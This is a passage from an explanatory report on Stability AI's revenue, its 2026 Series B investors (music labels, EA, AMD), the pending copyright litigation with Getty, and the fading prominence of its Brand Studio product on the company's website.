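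Sacra estimates Stability AI's revenue at $1.5 million in 2022, $8 million in 2023 and $50 million in 2024, and says most of it now comes from API credits and enterprise licences for image models. Elsewhere, the same profile puts revenue at less than $5 million a quarter, or below $20 million a year. That figure may be older, but outsiders can't check either one because Stability AI is a private company. Sacra also reports that in December 2024 Akkaraju said the company had no debt left and was growing at triple-digit rates. Nobody has published separate revenue for Brand Studio.

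If the estimates are roughly right, the company earned very little when it was most open, taking in $1.5 million in the year it released its first model for free. The new owners had good reason to look for paying customers, and the 2024 licence threshold let them do so while most individual users paid nothing.

### Partners and the Series B

Most of the new money has come from partners who want Stability AI's tools for their own business. WPP invested in March 2025. Sacra's *Stability AI Integrated into WPP Open* reports that WPP plans to build Stability AI's image, video, 3D and audio models into its operating system, which more than 69,000 people at WPP use. The £300 million a year that Sacra says WPP spends on AI and technology is its total budget for them, not a payment to Stability AI. People at WPP could become a large group of users for the image tools, though they may never see the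 name Brand Studio.

Universal Music Group formed an alliance with Stability AI in October 2025 to develop AI music tools, and Warner Music Group announced its own partnership a month later, according to Dina (2026) in *Universal, Warner and Sony just bought into an AI model*. Both then invested in Stability AI's Series B funding round, which the company announced on 25 August 2026. Sony Music Group also invested, although Dina notes that it has no comparable partnership. Music Week's *Stability AI secures $76m in new funding* says Stability AI is believed to be the first AI company in which all three major music groups have bought shares directly in a funding round.

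The round raised $76 million. The other new investors were the games publisher Electronic Arts, AMD Ventures and Pacific Alliance Ventures. Five earlier backers, including Sean Parker and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, invested again. The company did not disclose a valuation, so the size of the investors' stakes isn't known.

Stability AI says it has raised a total of $232 million under Akkaraju, through two rounds of share sales and some convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. SiliconANGLE's *Stability AI appoints new CEO and closes funding round reportedly worth $80M* (2024) puts the first round at a reported $80 million. If that figure is correct, the two rounds brought in about $156 million and the notes roughly $76 million. The total excludes money raised before June 2024, such as the $101 million that Sacra reports for October 2022.

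Stability AI says it will spend the new capital on its creative production products, applied research and professional services. Brand Studio would fit, because Stability AI calls it a creative production platform and the company's researchers train some of the Brand ID models. But the only recent product mentioned in the announcement is Stable Audio 3.0. Dina describes the company's focus on music, gaming and entertainment as narrower than it once was. Advertising appears only through WPP, an existing investor.

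In the announcement, Stability AI doesn't promise any new open models. But it describes Stable Audio 3.0 as "open-weight", so it evidently still sees published weights as a selling point, even to investors and record companies. Three of the investors own large music catalogues and may prefer that future models stay on servers where the company can control their use. There is no public evidence that they have asked for this.

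Stability AI still faced copyright cases when it raised the new money. Getty Images, a stock photograph agency, has sued it in Britain and the United States. According to Sacra, the High Court in London largely decided in Stability AI's favour on copyright, but found a limited infringement of Getty's trademarks because some generated pictures contained Getty watermarks. Any damages for that infringement are still undecided. The American case continues, as do cases by other content owners, and a defeat there could force Stability AI to pay penalties or buy licences for its training material.

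The American cases matter more to customers than the size of the funding round. A Brand ID model is probably adapted from Stable Diffusion or another open-weight model, so it carries at least as much legal risk as that model. The licensed training data behind Stable Audio 3.0 protects that product's users, but not customers who generate images.

### Brand Studio's standing in December 2026

Stability AI still had Brand Studio on its price list in mid-September 2026, and its current terms of service cover it.

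Brand Studio has become less prominent on the company's website, however. In early December, Stability AI led its home page with Stable Audio and invited visitors to try a new test version. The main menu linked to Stable Audio, the models, the API and the self-hosting licence, but no longer to Brand Studio. Further down the page, the company still offered marketing teams image tools to make "on-brand assets for every campaign".

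Stability AI does not appear to have announced that it is closing Brand Studio. The product may be missing from the menu because the company has decided to sell it mainly through its sales staff, or because it has put Stable Audio first for a current launch. But companies sometimes stop promoting a product well before they withdraw it, so the flask company would need a written answer from Stability AI about how long it will support Brand Studio.

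The change of emphasis also weakens the idea that the April launch set the company's direction. Eight months later, the top product on Stability AI's home page was a music tool, and people could download three of the four models in its newest family.
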